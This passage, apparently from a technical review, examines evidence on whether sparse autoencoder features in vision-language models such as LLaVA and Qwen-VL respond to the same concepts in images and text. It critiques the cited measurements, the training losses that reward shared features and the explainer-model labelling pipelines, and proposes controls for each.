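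Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, measured this effect on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A VLM asked to summarise a feature's examples in one step produced a valid summary for 66.4% of features at layer 5. The figure was 98.8% when a VLM first described each image region separately and a text-only model then did the summarising. The text-only model also judged whether a feature's image and text summaries agreed. Two groups using the same dictionary could therefore get quite different counts of shared features just because one used the simpler labelling pipeline.

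Similarity scores between short descriptions also need a baseline. Text encoders such as CLIP's tend to place short phrases fairly close together, so two unrelated descriptions may have a cosine similarity well above zero. If random pairs of descriptions often score above 0.7, the 90% in the table would be weak evidence that the descriptions match.

### Pictures and questions about the same class

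Another method starts from a concept, rather than a single feature, and compares the features it activates in text and in images. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder on middle-layer activations of LLaVA-1.5 as it captioned ImageNet pictures. For each class, they asked the model a question without an image, such as "What is a clock?", and recorded the active features. They then gave the model a picture from the class, asked for a description without naming the class, and recorded the features active in its response.

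Olson and colleagues found that the top 1% of features on the two sides overlapped heavily for nearly every class they examined. They present this result as preliminary and qualitative, and there is good reason to be cautious about it.

One limitation is that, for image inputs, the comparison uses the features active during the model's response. If LLaVA describes a picture of a clock, the response probably contains the word "clock", and a feature for that word will be active in both runs. The overlap then shows that text about clocks activates similar features, whether a picture or a question prompted it. It doesn't show that the image tokens activate them.

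The measurement also lacks a comparison between different classes. In a dictionary of 30,000 features, the top 1% is 300 features, and two random lists of 300 would share only about 3. Real lists can share far more for reasons unrelated to the class. If 150 of the 300 respond to the chat format or to ordinary English sentences, any two prompts will share at least 150. Comparing the clock picture with a question about whales would show how much of the overlap is due to clocks.

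### Clusters in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL

The increase with depth that Rajaram and colleagues found in LLaVA-NeXT does not hold for every VLM. Kachko and colleagues counted mixed regions of the residual stream in an older and a newer model. They divided the activations at a layer into 8,192 clusters instead of using a sparse autoencoder. Each cluster has a centre and ten directions in which its members vary, and every token belongs to its most probable cluster. They sampled up to ten image tokens and ten text tokens from each captioned picture, so neither kind could dominate. A cluster counts as mixed if neither kind makes up 80% or more of its tokens.

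| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 mixed clusters (layer 8) | 55 (layer 16) | 472 (layer 29) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 (layer 9) | 61 (layer 18) | 128 (layer 27) |

In LLaVA-1.5, the number of mixed clusters rises with depth. In Qwen3-VL, it is highest in the early layer, then drops and partly recovers. These patterns also held with different numbers of clusters and directions, and with cut-offs other than 80%.

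The difference may come from how the two models take in images. LLaVA inserts the projected patches once, at the input. Qwen3-VL uses DeepStack, which also adds features from several levels of the image encoder at several early layers of the language model. Kachko and colleagues note that early mixing is consistent with this design. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so confirming this explanation would require a comparison with a similar model without DeepStack.

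The mixed clusters examined were coherent. One in LLaVA-1.5 contained rockets and space launches in both pictures and text, and one in Qwen3-VL contained polar bears. At most 6% of clusters were mixed at any layer. This figure isn't comparable with the percentage of dictionary features that respond to both images and text, because a token belongs to one cluster but activates many features. A photo of a dog and the word "dog" could activate the same dog feature and still belong to different clusters, because they differ in many other ways. The cluster counts are more useful for comparing layers than for estimating how much a VLM shares between images and text.

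### Why a feature can look shared when it isn't

A few features in most dictionaries fire on nearly every token. They pass the firing test automatically, and an explainer model may still label them by naming whatever the five examples happen to have in common. A cut-off on firing rate, like the one Venhoff and colleagues used, is needed to remove them, although any exact limit is arbitrary.

Features for position and format are harder to classify. A feature that marks the beginning of a segment might fire on the first patch of an image and on the first word of a question. Its image and text descriptions would match, and it does respond to the same thing in both. But a reader told that 5% of features are shared will probably think of concepts like dogs and clocks, so it's better to count position and format features separately.

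The most serious problem, which also affects the text-position dictionaries of Batra and colleagues, is that attention can copy information from an image into the text tokens after it. If a user uploads a photo of a dog and asks, "What is it doing?", a feature that detects dogs only in pictures could fire on the word "it". The feature would pass the firing test even if it never responded to the word "dog" in a document without pictures.

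This copying could also account for part of the increase in sharing with depth. *When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) measures how much of each image token the text tokens of the same input can explain. On the POPE questions, this share reaches 0.209 at the last layer, about 29 times the roughly 0.007 that about 30 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would explain. The paper attributes the increase to text tokens gathering more visual information from layer to layer. If so, the two kinds of token become more alike partly because the text tokens change, not only because the image tokens come to resemble words.

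However, random directions are a weak baseline, because if all tokens in a layer share a large component, any text token will explain part of any image token. Text tokens from a run with a different picture would be a better comparison, because they share that component but contain no information about the original picture.

Captions make the copying problem worse. Suppose the dog feature that responds only to pictures fires on the word "it" in the caption "A dog is on the lawn, and it is looking at a ball." A rater who looks at several such captions may describe the text side as "dogs" because the captions are all about dogs. This matches the image side, but only because of the captions. Rajaram and colleagues used captioned images for both sides, and Liao and colleagues used captions that a VLM had written for the same set of pictures. Lanza and colleagues gave the explainer the matching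 question and answer when it described the images, and the matching pictures when it described the text. This may improve the labels, but it also gives the two descriptions more in common.

### Controls

The simplest control is to take the text examples from runs without images. Removing the images and keeping the same captions is better than switching to a different text collection, because only the influence of the image changes. A feature that is active on "dog" in the caption alone responds to text, while a feature that was active on "it" only when the image was present will no longer be active.

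Shuffling the images tests the same thing from another angle. Each caption gets a picture from a different sample, so the words and the picture no longer agree. Batra and colleagues used a version of this when they swapped the pictures for features they had already selected. The table shows what to expect at the text tokens for three kinds of feature:

| Kind of feature | Caption names a dog, no picture | Caption names a dog, picture of a car | Caption doesn't name a dog, picture of a dog | No dog in either |
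|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dog feature | active | active | possibly active, by copying | inactive |
| Picture-only dog feature | inactive | inactive | possibly active, by copying | inactive |
| Always-active or format feature | active | active | active | active |

A feature that responds only to pictures of dogs differs from one that responds to both pictures and text about dogs only when the caption names a dog and the picture doesn't show one. Ordinary captioned images never include this case. The image side doesn't need an equivalent control if the image comes before the text.

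A final control measures how often features pass the test by chance. It pairs each feature with a randomly chosen one that fires on about the same share of image tokens and the same share of text tokens, then compares the image side of the original with the text side of its partner. Matching the firing rates matters because features that fire often pass more easily than rare ones, whatever they represent. The control adds little computation to the machine-matched test because the descriptions already exist.

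The accidental pass rate can then correct the count. If a share $p$ of the real features pass and a share $f$ of the mismatched pairs pass, the share that is really shared is at least:

$$s = \frac{p - f}{1 - f}$$

The corrected share is a lower limit because it assumes that every shared feature passes. Of Lanza and colleagues' 249 features, 53% passed at a threshold of 0.8 and 90% passed at 0.7. If, hypothetically, 20% of mismatched pairs passed at 0.8 and 70% passed at 0.7, the corrected shares would be 41% and 65%. The real pass rates for mismatched pairs would be easy to compute from the existing descriptions, and would show how much of the gap between the thresholds comes from accidental matches.

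## Training methods meant to produce shared features

A dictionary can end up with few shared features even if the VLM represents pictures and words in closely related ways, because separate entries for the two often give better reconstruction in ordinary training. Several groups have changed the loss or the architecture to get more shared features. Most of this work uses CLIP-type embeddings, and only part of it applies to the language layers.

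### Why one concept can take up two features

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions, a picture of a dog had the activation (1, 0), and the word "dog" had (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.6, so they are related but point in different directions. A dictionary that uses one feature per token can have a feature for each direction or a single one halfway between them:

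| Dictionary | Output for the picture | Output for the word | Squared error on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| One shared feature, (0.89, 0.45) | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.2 |

A shared feature produces the same output for a picture of a dog and the word "dog", so it loses whatever distinguishes them. If the image and text directions have cosine $\rho$, the error is $(1-\rho)/2$ of the activation's squared length, which is zero only if the directions are identical.

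A dictionary could also reconstruct both activations perfectly by using two features per token, the shared feature and a second one for "picture" or "word". But TopK and an L1 penalty both discourage using two active features where one is enough.

Making the dictionary smaller doesn't reliably produce shared features. When there are too few entries, training merges the directions that are closest, whatever they represent. If the directions for pictures of beagles and pictures of terriers have a cosine of 0.9, merging them causes an error of 0.05 on each, a quarter of the error from merging the direction for pictures of dogs with the direction for the word "dog".

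If a VLM's training sample has 19 image tokens for every text token, the best shared direction in the example lies almost exactly along the picture's direction. The error is then close to zero on the picture and 0.62 on the word. Merging the two directions therefore gives an average error of only 0.03, but nearly all of that error is on the text tokens.

### Evidence from CLIP-type embeddings

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, proved a general version of this result and tested whether the directions differ in practice. They used CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, which place pictures and captions in one embedding space. For each model, they trained one sparse autoencoder on embeddings of MS COCO pictures and another on embeddings of their captions. They then looked for pairs of features, one from each autoencoder, whose activations rose and fell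 together across matching pictures and captions.

More strongly correlated features tended to have closer decoder directions. But even for pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) was typically well above zero. In CLIP, a baseball feature for pictures and one for captions had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. Merging them would lose 21% of their squared length. The pattern also held in larger versions of the four models.

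Some of this distance could come from training noise. One could find out how much by training two dictionaries on the picture embeddings with different random seeds and measuring the distance between their matching features.

Lee and colleagues also prove that if the embeddings of matching pictures and captions have an average cosine similarity below 1, at least one concept must have two directions. The proof assumes that an embedding is only a sum of concept directions. If every picture embedding also contained the same constant vector, picture and caption embeddings would differ even if every concept had a single direction. The autoencoder in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* allows for such an offset by learning one constant vector for images and another for text.

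*Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) attributes the split to the autoencoder's threshold rather than to the features' directions. It found that most features are active mainly for one kind of input, but that many of their directions lie close to a subspace that images and text share. Suppose the dog direction has a dot product of 3.0 with a photo and 0.9 with a caption. An offset of −1 leaves activations of 2.0 and 0, so the feature looks picture-only although both inputs contain its direction. Comparing the dot products before the threshold would show which explanation fits a given feature.

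### What carries over to the language layers

The geometric argument holds for any set of vectors, including residual-stream activations. The measured distances do not apply to LLaVA, because its training, unlike CLIP's, does not directly reward similarity between a picture and its caption. Lee and colleagues list LLaVA-type models as future work.

The distance between picture and word directions probably also depends on the layer. Venhoff and colleagues found that text-trained features fitted image tokens poorly in Gemma's early layers and much better from about layer 18. If picture and word directions converge in the same way, a shared feature would fit the activations worse in the early layers, where the VLM seems to use the image tokens most, than in the late ones.

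Pairing features is also harder, because a language layer has hundreds of image tokens per picture and no text token that corresponds to a particular patch. One could take each feature's highest activation separately over the image tokens and the caption tokens. The model would have to process the captions without the picture, so that the caption tokens could not copy information from the image tokens.

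### Losses that reward agreement

The most direct remedy is to add a term to the loss that is lower when a picture and its caption activate the same features. Let $u_j$ be the activation of feature $j$ on the picture and $v_j$ its activation on the caption. The group-sparse loss from *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* adds

$$\lambda \sum_j \sqrt{u_j^2 + v_j^2}$$

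In the two-dimensional example, two separate features with activations of 1 each have a sparsity penalty of 2 before scaling by $\lambda$. A shared feature with an activation of 0.89 on both tokens has a penalty of 1.26. With the squared error on both tokens included, the total loss is $2\lambda$ for separate features and $0.4 + 1.26\lambda$ for the shared one. Separate features have the lowest loss when $\lambda$ is below 0.54, and the shared feature does when $\lambda$ is between 0.54 and 1.26. Above 1.26, the loss is lowest when no feature fires.

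The Iso-Energy alignment loss subtracts $\lambda \sum_j u_j v_j$ instead, which directly rewards features for being active on both inputs. The shared feature then gives the lower loss when $\lambda > 0.5$.

According to the group-sparse paper, one can make a split dictionary on an aligned embedding space more shared while keeping a similar reconstruction loss. Lee and colleagues measured a noticeable drawback when they trained autoencoders on CLIP embeddings of about 2.8 million picture-caption pairs and tested them on other datasets. Retrieval is the share of MS COCO pictures whose correct caption ranked first based only on the autoencoder's activations, and zero-shot accuracy is the share of ImageNet pictures matched to the correct class name.

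| Training method | Error, smaller CLIP | Retrieval | Zero-shot | Error, larger CLIP | Retrieval | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary for both | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% | 0.119 | 18.2% | 38.9% |
| With Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% | 0.119 | 16.8% | 39.4% |
| With group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% | 0.137 | 14.2% | 45.0% |
| Separate dictionaries | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.117 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
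| Separate, paired afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% | 0.117 | 22.6% | 35.9% |

On the larger model, the group-sparse loss raised zero-shot accuracy by 6 points, lowered retrieval by 4 points and increased the error by 15%. On the smaller model, it raised all three. With 64 active features per embedding instead of 32, the group-sparse loss increased the error on the smaller model by 44%, from 0.063 to 0.091.

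The classification and retrieval results moved in opposite directions, possibly because the two tasks need different information. Recognising a class requires only that a dog photo and the word "dog" activate the same feature. Retrieval requires distinguishing one dog photo from another, and a loss that favours a few shared features may discard the details needed to do so. The Iso-Energy loss barely changed the error, which suggests that it merged few features at its usual weight.

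Lee and colleagues propose the method in the last row of the table. They train one dictionary on pictures and one on captions, compute the correlation between every picture feature and every caption feature, and use a standard matching algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They then renumber the caption features so that paired features have the same index. Renumbering doesn't change any feature's direction, so the reconstruction error stays the same.

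This method gave the best retrieval on both models, though the group-sparse loss gave better zero-shot accuracy. The matching algorithm pairs almost every live feature with another, including features for things that captions never mention, so using it to count shared features would also require a minimum correlation.

Lee and colleagues also compared a single dictionary with two dictionaries half its size, using artificial embeddings whose concept directions they had chosen. The single dictionary had lower error when the image and text directions were identical. When the directions were close but not identical, it tended to merge them and had higher error.

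In *VL-SAE*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on representations from CLIP and LLaVA and built the pairing of images and text into the architecture. One encoder computes activations for images and text from their distance to each feature's vector, so similar inputs get similar activations. Each kind of input has its own decoder. In the two-dimensional example, one feature could fire on both the picture and the word while each decoder added the right direction, so sharing the feature wouldn't have to make reconstruction worse.

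A sparse autoencoder can give a matching image and text similar activations only if their representations are already close. Shen and colleagues therefore first align image and text representations by cosine similarity, and they report better zero-shot classification and fewer hallucinated objects. For LLaVA, however, the shared features describe the aligned representations, in which images and text may be more similar than they are in the model's own layers.

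### Tidier image features, and fewer that respond to text

Liao and colleagues took an indirect approach, using a loss that applies only to image patches and does not reward agreement with text. They reasoned that a feature that fires on both a bench and the grass around it will also be hard to match with text. They trained dictionaries of 114,688 features on layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compared them with ordinary TopK dictionaries with $k = 256$.

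Their method first divides each picture into 20 regions by clustering patches that attend to each other and lie close together. For feature $j$ and region $g$, let $s_{gj}$ be the square root of the number of patches in the region on which the feature fires. Training adds two penalties to the usual loss:

$$0.1 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \Big(\sum_g s_{gj}\Big)^2 \;+\; 0.01 \cdot \frac{1}{G}\sum_g \sum_j s_{gj}$$

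Here $N$ is the number of features and $G$ the number of regions. The first sum discourages a feature from firing in several regions. A feature's squared term is 4 if it fires on four patches of one region and 8 if it fires on two patches in each of two regions. The second sum encourages the patches of a region to use the same features. One feature that covers four patches adds 2, while four features that cover one patch each add 4 in total.

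Reconstruction appears to get only slightly worse. Explained variance stayed above 0.99, and the dictionaries used about 180 to 215 features per token instead of 256. But the relative increase in error could still be large, for example if the unexplained variance rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. Liao and colleagues don't report loss or accuracy with the reconstructions spliced into the model, so the effect on Qwen's answers is unknown.

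The features matched the regions better. At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's patches and its best-fitting region rose from 0.52 to 0.59. This is a weak test, because the regions come from the same clustering method that the loss uses. But the patches within a region didn't share more features. In a test of the separate penalties, the overlap between the patches' active features was 0.20 without penalties and 0.15 with both.

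For shared features, the results depend on the denominator. Liao and colleagues report that among features with both an image description and a text description, the two descriptions agreed more often. But at every layer, fewer features had both. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all labelled features whose descriptions agree:

| Layer | Features with both descriptions, ordinary → structured | Of those, descriptions agree | Share of all labelled features |
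|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

At three of the four layers, the structured dictionary has a smaller share of features that demonstrably respond to the same concept in images and text. Its higher agreement rate could be a selection effect. If the penalties mainly turn unclear features that respond to both images and text into image-only ones, the agreement rate will rise without any feature improving. Training both dictionaries from the same initial weights and tracking individual features would show whether this happened.

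The method may still be useful for getting cleaner image features, but the evidence doesn't support using it to get more shared ones.

### SAE++ and concepts at several levels

Zhao and colleagues address a different problem: an ordinary dictionary is a flat list, in which nothing connects a truck feature to a jeep feature. Their method, SAE++, trains a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. Each direction is a vector of the same length as the model's activations, so the second autoencoder can take it as input. If the truck and jeep directions both activate the same second-level feature, that feature may stand for vehicles. The two autoencoders train together, with the second's loss added to the first's.

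This differs from stacking autoencoders, where the second compresses the activations of the first. Zhao and colleagues show that a second level with only two active features generally can't preserve all the combinations that a first level with six can produce.

To compare methods, they averaged the embeddings of the pictures that activate each first-level feature, then measured how similar these averages were for features in the same second-level group. The maximum is 1. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the only model in which they used a language layer (layer 39), the scores were:

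| Pictures | Stacked | Matryoshka | SAE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| COCO | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| iNaturalist (animals and plants) | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

A Matryoshka dictionary has levels because training requires small groups of its features to reconstruct the activation on their own, while larger groups add detail.

High scores don't necessarily mean good hierarchies. The median group on COCO scored 0.997, which is surprisingly high for groups meant to contain different things, such as trucks and jeeps. Several copies of one feature would score that high, as would several features that fire on almost every picture. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't penalise duplicates. The score also uses only pictures, so it can't show whether a "vehicle" feature responds to the word "vehicle".

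The score doesn't include reconstruction error, which the second loss could increase because it pulls the first-level directions towards ones that a smaller dictionary can rebuild. There is evidence that it moves these directions. On Qwen3-VL's image encoder, blocking gradients between the two levels reduced the ImageNet score from 0.78 to 0.71 or 0.63, depending on how much was blocked. Clustering the first-level directions afterwards with a standard algorithm gave 0.70. So clustering alone recovers most of the structure, and joint training adds some more by changing the features.

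### Whether the loss creates the sharing

Any training method that rewards agreement may produce sharing that the VLM doesn't have. In the two-dimensional example, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.6 under the group-sparse loss replaces two features with one, although the activations haven't changed. The number of shared features in such a dictionary therefore depends partly on the choice of $\lambda$.

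Ordinary training isn't neutral either, which weakens the objection. It favours separate features whenever the directions differ at all. The group-sparse loss also raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet pictures from 15.7% to 26.6%, using a dictionary trained on other data. Accuracy wouldn't have improved if the loss had only joined unrelated pictures and words. But CLIP's training had already linked pictures to words, so the result doesn't show that the same loss would find real links in LLaVA.

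One control is to repeat the training with captions assigned to the wrong pictures. The loss still rewards agreement within each pair, but the picture and caption no longer have anything in common beyond what all pictures and captions share. If the same test finds nearly as many shared features in the resulting dictionary as in the original, the loss is producing most of them.

A stronger test replaces a concept's image direction with its text direction inside the VLM. It uses separate dictionaries for image tokens and text tokens, trained without rewarding agreement between them, at a layer where the model still depends on the image tokens. For a photo of a dog, the experimenter subtracts the contribution of the image dictionary's dog feature at every image token where it fires, adds the text dictionary's dog direction at the same strength, and then asks the model "What animal is this?"

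| Change at the image tokens | Answer if the model treats the directions alike | Answer if only the dictionary merged them |
|---|---|---|
| None | dog | dog |
| Remove the picture direction | often wrong | often wrong |
| Replace it with the word direction | dog | often wrong |
| Replace it with a random direction that has the same cosine to the picture direction | often wrong | often wrong |

The last row is needed because the two directions overlap. Their cosine is 0.6, so adding the word direction restores 60% of the picture direction, which might be enough by itself to produce the right answer. The swap is evidence of real sharing only if the word direction works better than the random one.

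In a related experiment on CLIP, Lee and colleagues found the caption feature most associated with each of 80 kinds of object. They added the direction of the paired picture feature to pictures without the object, then checked whether the pictures most similar to the result contained the object. Their paired dictionaries did better than dictionaries trained with either agreement loss. This shows that the pairing was often right, but the experiment didn't test whether the two directions are interchangeable, because it didn't add the caption direction to pictures.

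## Labelling features with a multimodal model

To test whether a VLM treats a picture of a dog and the word "dog" alike, researchers need to know which features respond to dogs. Training doesn't label the features, and there are too many to label by hand, so researchers use an explainer model to label them.

### From 46,684 images to a short phrase

Zhang and colleagues describe their pipeline as the first to do this for a multimodal model. It has five steps:

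1. They run LLaVA-NeXT-8B on 46,684 images, some from its training data and some from other datasets, and record the active features at the 576 image tokens of each. They leave out the enlarged tiles that the model can also process.
2. For each feature, they average the activation over the 576 patches of every image and keep the five images with the highest averages.
3. In those five images, they black out the patches where the feature is not active.
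4. They give the masked images to LLaVA-OneVision-72B and ask for a short description of what the visible regions share. If it finds no pattern, or only a few scattered spots, it is supposed to answer "Unable to produce descriptions".
5. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, shortens the answer, for example from "The feature activates on the train tracks" to "Train tracks".

The first step is practical because TopK leaves only 256 features active per token. Storing only those takes 6.9 billion activation values, compared with 3.5 trillion for all 131,072 features.

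"Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models" uses LLaVA-OneVision to label the features of an 8B LLaVA model with one-ninth as many parameters. For each feature, LLaVA-OneVision receives five partly blacked-out pictures, but not the smaller model's activations or any information about how the feature affects the output. The label is therefore the larger model's guess at what the pictures have in common. For example, LLaVA-OneVision might recognise a terrier in patches where the smaller model represents only brown fur.

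### What averaging over patches favours

The choice of the five images matters a great deal, because the explainer sees nothing else. Suppose a feature fires at strength 10 on one patch of a street photo, where there is a stop sign, and at strength 0.1 on every patch of a foggy landscape. The averages are:

$$\frac{10}{576} \approx 0.017 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{576 \times 0.1}{576} = 0.1$$

The landscape scores almost six times as high as the sign, although the feature responded most strongly to the sign. The sign would have to cover six patches at full strength to rank above the landscape. If five such landscapes fill the list, masking doesn't help, because every patch is active and the explainer is shown the whole scene. It will probably label the feature "fog" or "landscape".

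TopK removes some faint activations, but with 256 features allowed per token, many weak ones survive. Averaging is also the usual choice for vision models, according to Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*. Other rules order the two images differently:

| Activation pattern | Average | Root mean square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
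| 10 on one patch, 0 elsewhere | 0.017 | 0.42 | 10 |
| 0.1 on every patch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ranking images by their maximum activation has the opposite weakness, because one stray patch can put an image at the top. A quick check is to pick the five images under two of these rules. If the lists have no images in common, the label depends on the rule as much as on the feature.

### Overlap, CLIP similarity and two kinds of judge

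Zhang and colleagues score each label in two ways. The first score measures how well the patches where the feature is active match the location of the labelled thing in the image. Grounding DINO, a detector, locates the thing, and SAM, a segmentation model, outlines it. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of patches that are both active and inside the outline divided by the number that are active, inside the outline, or both. If a "train tracks" feature is active on 40 patches, the outline covers 60 and they share 30, the IoU is 30/70, or 0.43. The second score is the cosine similarity between the label and the image, computed with a CLIP model and multiplied by 100.

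They also asked GPT-4o and people whether labels fitted the highlighted regions. GPT-4o judged 600 labels, and two experts checked each of another 60. Llama 3.1 70B had sorted the labels into six categories:

| Category | IoU | CLIP score (random images) | Accepted by GPT-4o | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 24.4 (18.1) | 93% | 70% |
| Object | 0.19 | 24.0 (18.2) | 84% | 85% |
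| Part | 0.21 | 23.5 (18.1) | 90% | 60% |
| Material | 0.39 | 24.1 (18.1) | 100% | 95% |
| Texture | 0.21 | 20.9 (18.4) | 85% | 80% |
| Colour | 0.10 | 20.3 (19.6) | 92% | 60% |
| All | 0.20 | 23.6 (18.2) | 89% | 75% |

On five randomly chosen images, the IoU was 0.005, so the pipeline's 0.20 is 40 times higher. This is a weak baseline because a random image seldom contains the labelled thing and the feature seldom fires on it, so the overlap is near zero whatever the label's quality. A harder test would keep the five top images and swap in the label of another feature that is active on them. A feature for dogs' ears should then score higher with "dog ears" than with "dog collar".

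An IoU of 0.20 is also modest. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share a third of their area. But a low score doesn't always mean a wrong label. Zhang and colleagues consider the labels "street lamps and signs" and "written words or phrase" accurate, though they score 0.17 and 0.10. The shortening model, the detector and the segmentation model can each make a mistake that lowers the score of a good label. Some labels also describe things that have no outline. For a feature that responds to happiness, the detector still has to mark some part of the picture as "happiness".

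The choice of dictionary matters too. In the earlier small comparison of layers, 100 features from another dictionary at layer 25 averaged 0.31. On Qwen2.5-VL, Zhang and colleagues report an IoU of 26.67, presumably a percentage, and a CLIP score of 28.0.

The colour labels are the least trustworthy. Their CLIP score is only 0.7 above that of random images, their IoU is the lowest, and people rejected four in ten, while GPT-4o accepted 92%. Either GPT-4o is too lenient or the human acceptance rate was low by chance. If the 60 labels people checked were spread evenly over the six categories, only ten were colour labels, and the standard error of a 60% rate would be about 15 points. Over all 60 labels it is about 6 points, so the gap between the overall acceptance rates, 75% for people and 89% for GPT-4o, is probably real. GPT-4o's six category rates average 91%, slightly more than the total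 Zhang and colleagues list. Giving GPT-4o some deliberately mismatched labels would show how often it accepts wrong ones.

### How much of the dictionary has a label

These scores cover a small part of the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues evaluated 5,000 of the 131,072 features, or 3.8%, because of the cost. Only labelled features can have a score, and Lanza and colleagues counted 1,391 features with a visual label among the first 5,000. The averages therefore seem to rest on about 1% of the dictionary.

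The other 3,609 features have no label but may still be meaningful. Many probably respond to text, and the pipeline has no step for labelling text features. Others may respond to things that rarely occur in the image collection, which has fewer than half as many images as the dictionary has features. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have classed some features as inactive because the collection was too small.

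The 0.20 average also may not apply to the rest of the dictionary. It leaves out the hardest cases, because the explainer did not label features whose examples had no clear pattern.

### Adding the question and answer

Lanza and colleagues argue that masking removes too much context. A few visible patches of blue could be sky, water or a car door. They kept the black masks but added the question and answer that accompanied each image in the LLaVA-NeXT data, and told the explainer to rely mainly on the image. To label text activations as well, they put brackets around the words on which the feature fired and sent the explainer the passages with their images.

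Their score measures whether a label can be told apart from the others. CLIP computes the similarity between each feature's five images and every label in the set, and the method gets a point if the feature's own label ranks first. A second version gives a point if the label ranks in the top five. They repeated both with ALIGN.

| Score | Zhang and colleagues' labels (1,391) | Lanza and colleagues' labels (602) |
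|---|---|---|
| First place, CLIP | 15%, or 209 features | 45%, or 271 features |
| Top five, CLIP | 31%, or 431 features | 79%, or 476 features |
| First place, ALIGN | 13%, or 181 features | 47%, or 283 features |
| Top five, ALIGN | 27%, or 376 features | 80%, or 482 features |

The percentages are published figures. Each count is the percentage multiplied by the number of visual labels, including multimodal ones, that the method produced for the same 5,000 features. This assumes that the ranking used exactly those labels.

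Most of the improvement in the rate comes from writing fewer labels. With CLIP, the revised method got 1.3 times as many labels into first place from a set 2.3 times smaller, which together give the threefold increase. The number of labels that reached the top five rose by only 10%. The revised explainer seems mainly to have skipped features it would have labelled badly.

A smaller set also makes the test easier, because each label has fewer rivals. We can estimate by how much from the old method's own results. Suppose that 57% of its 1,391 labels disappeared at random, leaving 602. A label in place $r$ would move up to first if all $r-1$ labels above it disappeared, which has a probability of about $0.57^{\,r-1}$. The old method had 15% of its labels in first place, 7% in second, 4% in third, 3% in fourth and 2% in fifth, so its new first-place rate would be about

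$$0.15 + 0.07 \times 0.57 + 0.04 \times 0.32 + 0.03 \times 0.18 + 0.02 \times 0.10 \approx 0.21$$

Losing rivals would therefore account for about 6 of the 30 points.

The scoring images may also favour the revised labels. Black masks made CLIP and ALIGN less reliable, so Lanza and colleagues blurred the inactive patches for scoring instead. A tennis court is still recognisable when blurred, so a label like "a tennis match", which the question and answer could have suggested, would score well even if the feature responds only to the net.

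A fair comparison would take the features that both methods labelled, rank each label against the same set of rivals, and use images that neither explainer saw. The abstract's claim is that visual concept quality improved by up to 45% (a difference in percentage points, averaged over the five ranking thresholds). Until someone makes that comparison, the evidence supports only a narrower claim, that the revised method gives fewer labels and a larger share of them distinguish their feature from others. This is more useful to someone who needs a handful of reliable features than to someone who wants to know what the whole dictionary contains.

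Lanza and colleagues also compared how well the images matched six broad categories, such as "scene" or "material". The average CLIP score was 22.0 for the revised labels and 20.8 for the old ones, and the average ALIGN scores were 16.74 and 16.72. If the six scores for each image add up to 100, as they seem to, guessing would give an average of 16.7. In that case, ALIGN did no better than chance with either set of labels, so its scores don't show which set is better.

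They tested the text labels with two standard methods from work on language models. In detection, a model reads a label and several passages and picks the passages that contain the concept. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked words in a passage fit the label. The LLaVA labels scored 0.78 on detection and 0.80 on fuzzing, similar to labels for dictionaries on two text-only models, Llama 3.1 8B (0.81 and 0.83) and Gemma 2 9B (0.76 and 0.74).

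### Labels for spatial features

Batra and colleagues used labels for a different purpose. They wanted to describe features they had already picked out because the features seemed to matter for a task, such as judging spatial relations. These features come from text-position dictionaries, so the labels describe activations at words, not image patches.

For each feature, they collected the strongest samples from VQAv2 and from VSR, a dataset of images with statements about where things are. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description. They then tested the description in a held-out classification task and reported the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of predicted activations that are real) and recall $R$ (the share of real activations that the model predicted):

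$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One example is a feature in LLaVA-MORE labelled "facing direction relations", which has an F1 of 0.8 on held-out samples. Scoring a label on held-out samples is clearly better than scoring it on the images that produced it. But the F1 needs a baseline, because if half of the held-out samples activate the feature, a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

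The choice of samples could also make any feature look spatial. Every VSR statement describes a relation between objects, so the strongest VSR samples of almost any feature will have some relation in common. Samples from a dataset about other things, such as colours or brands, could let the explainer find a different pattern. Batra and colleagues use the labels only as a qualitative check, after a light review by hand, and base their main claims on interventions.

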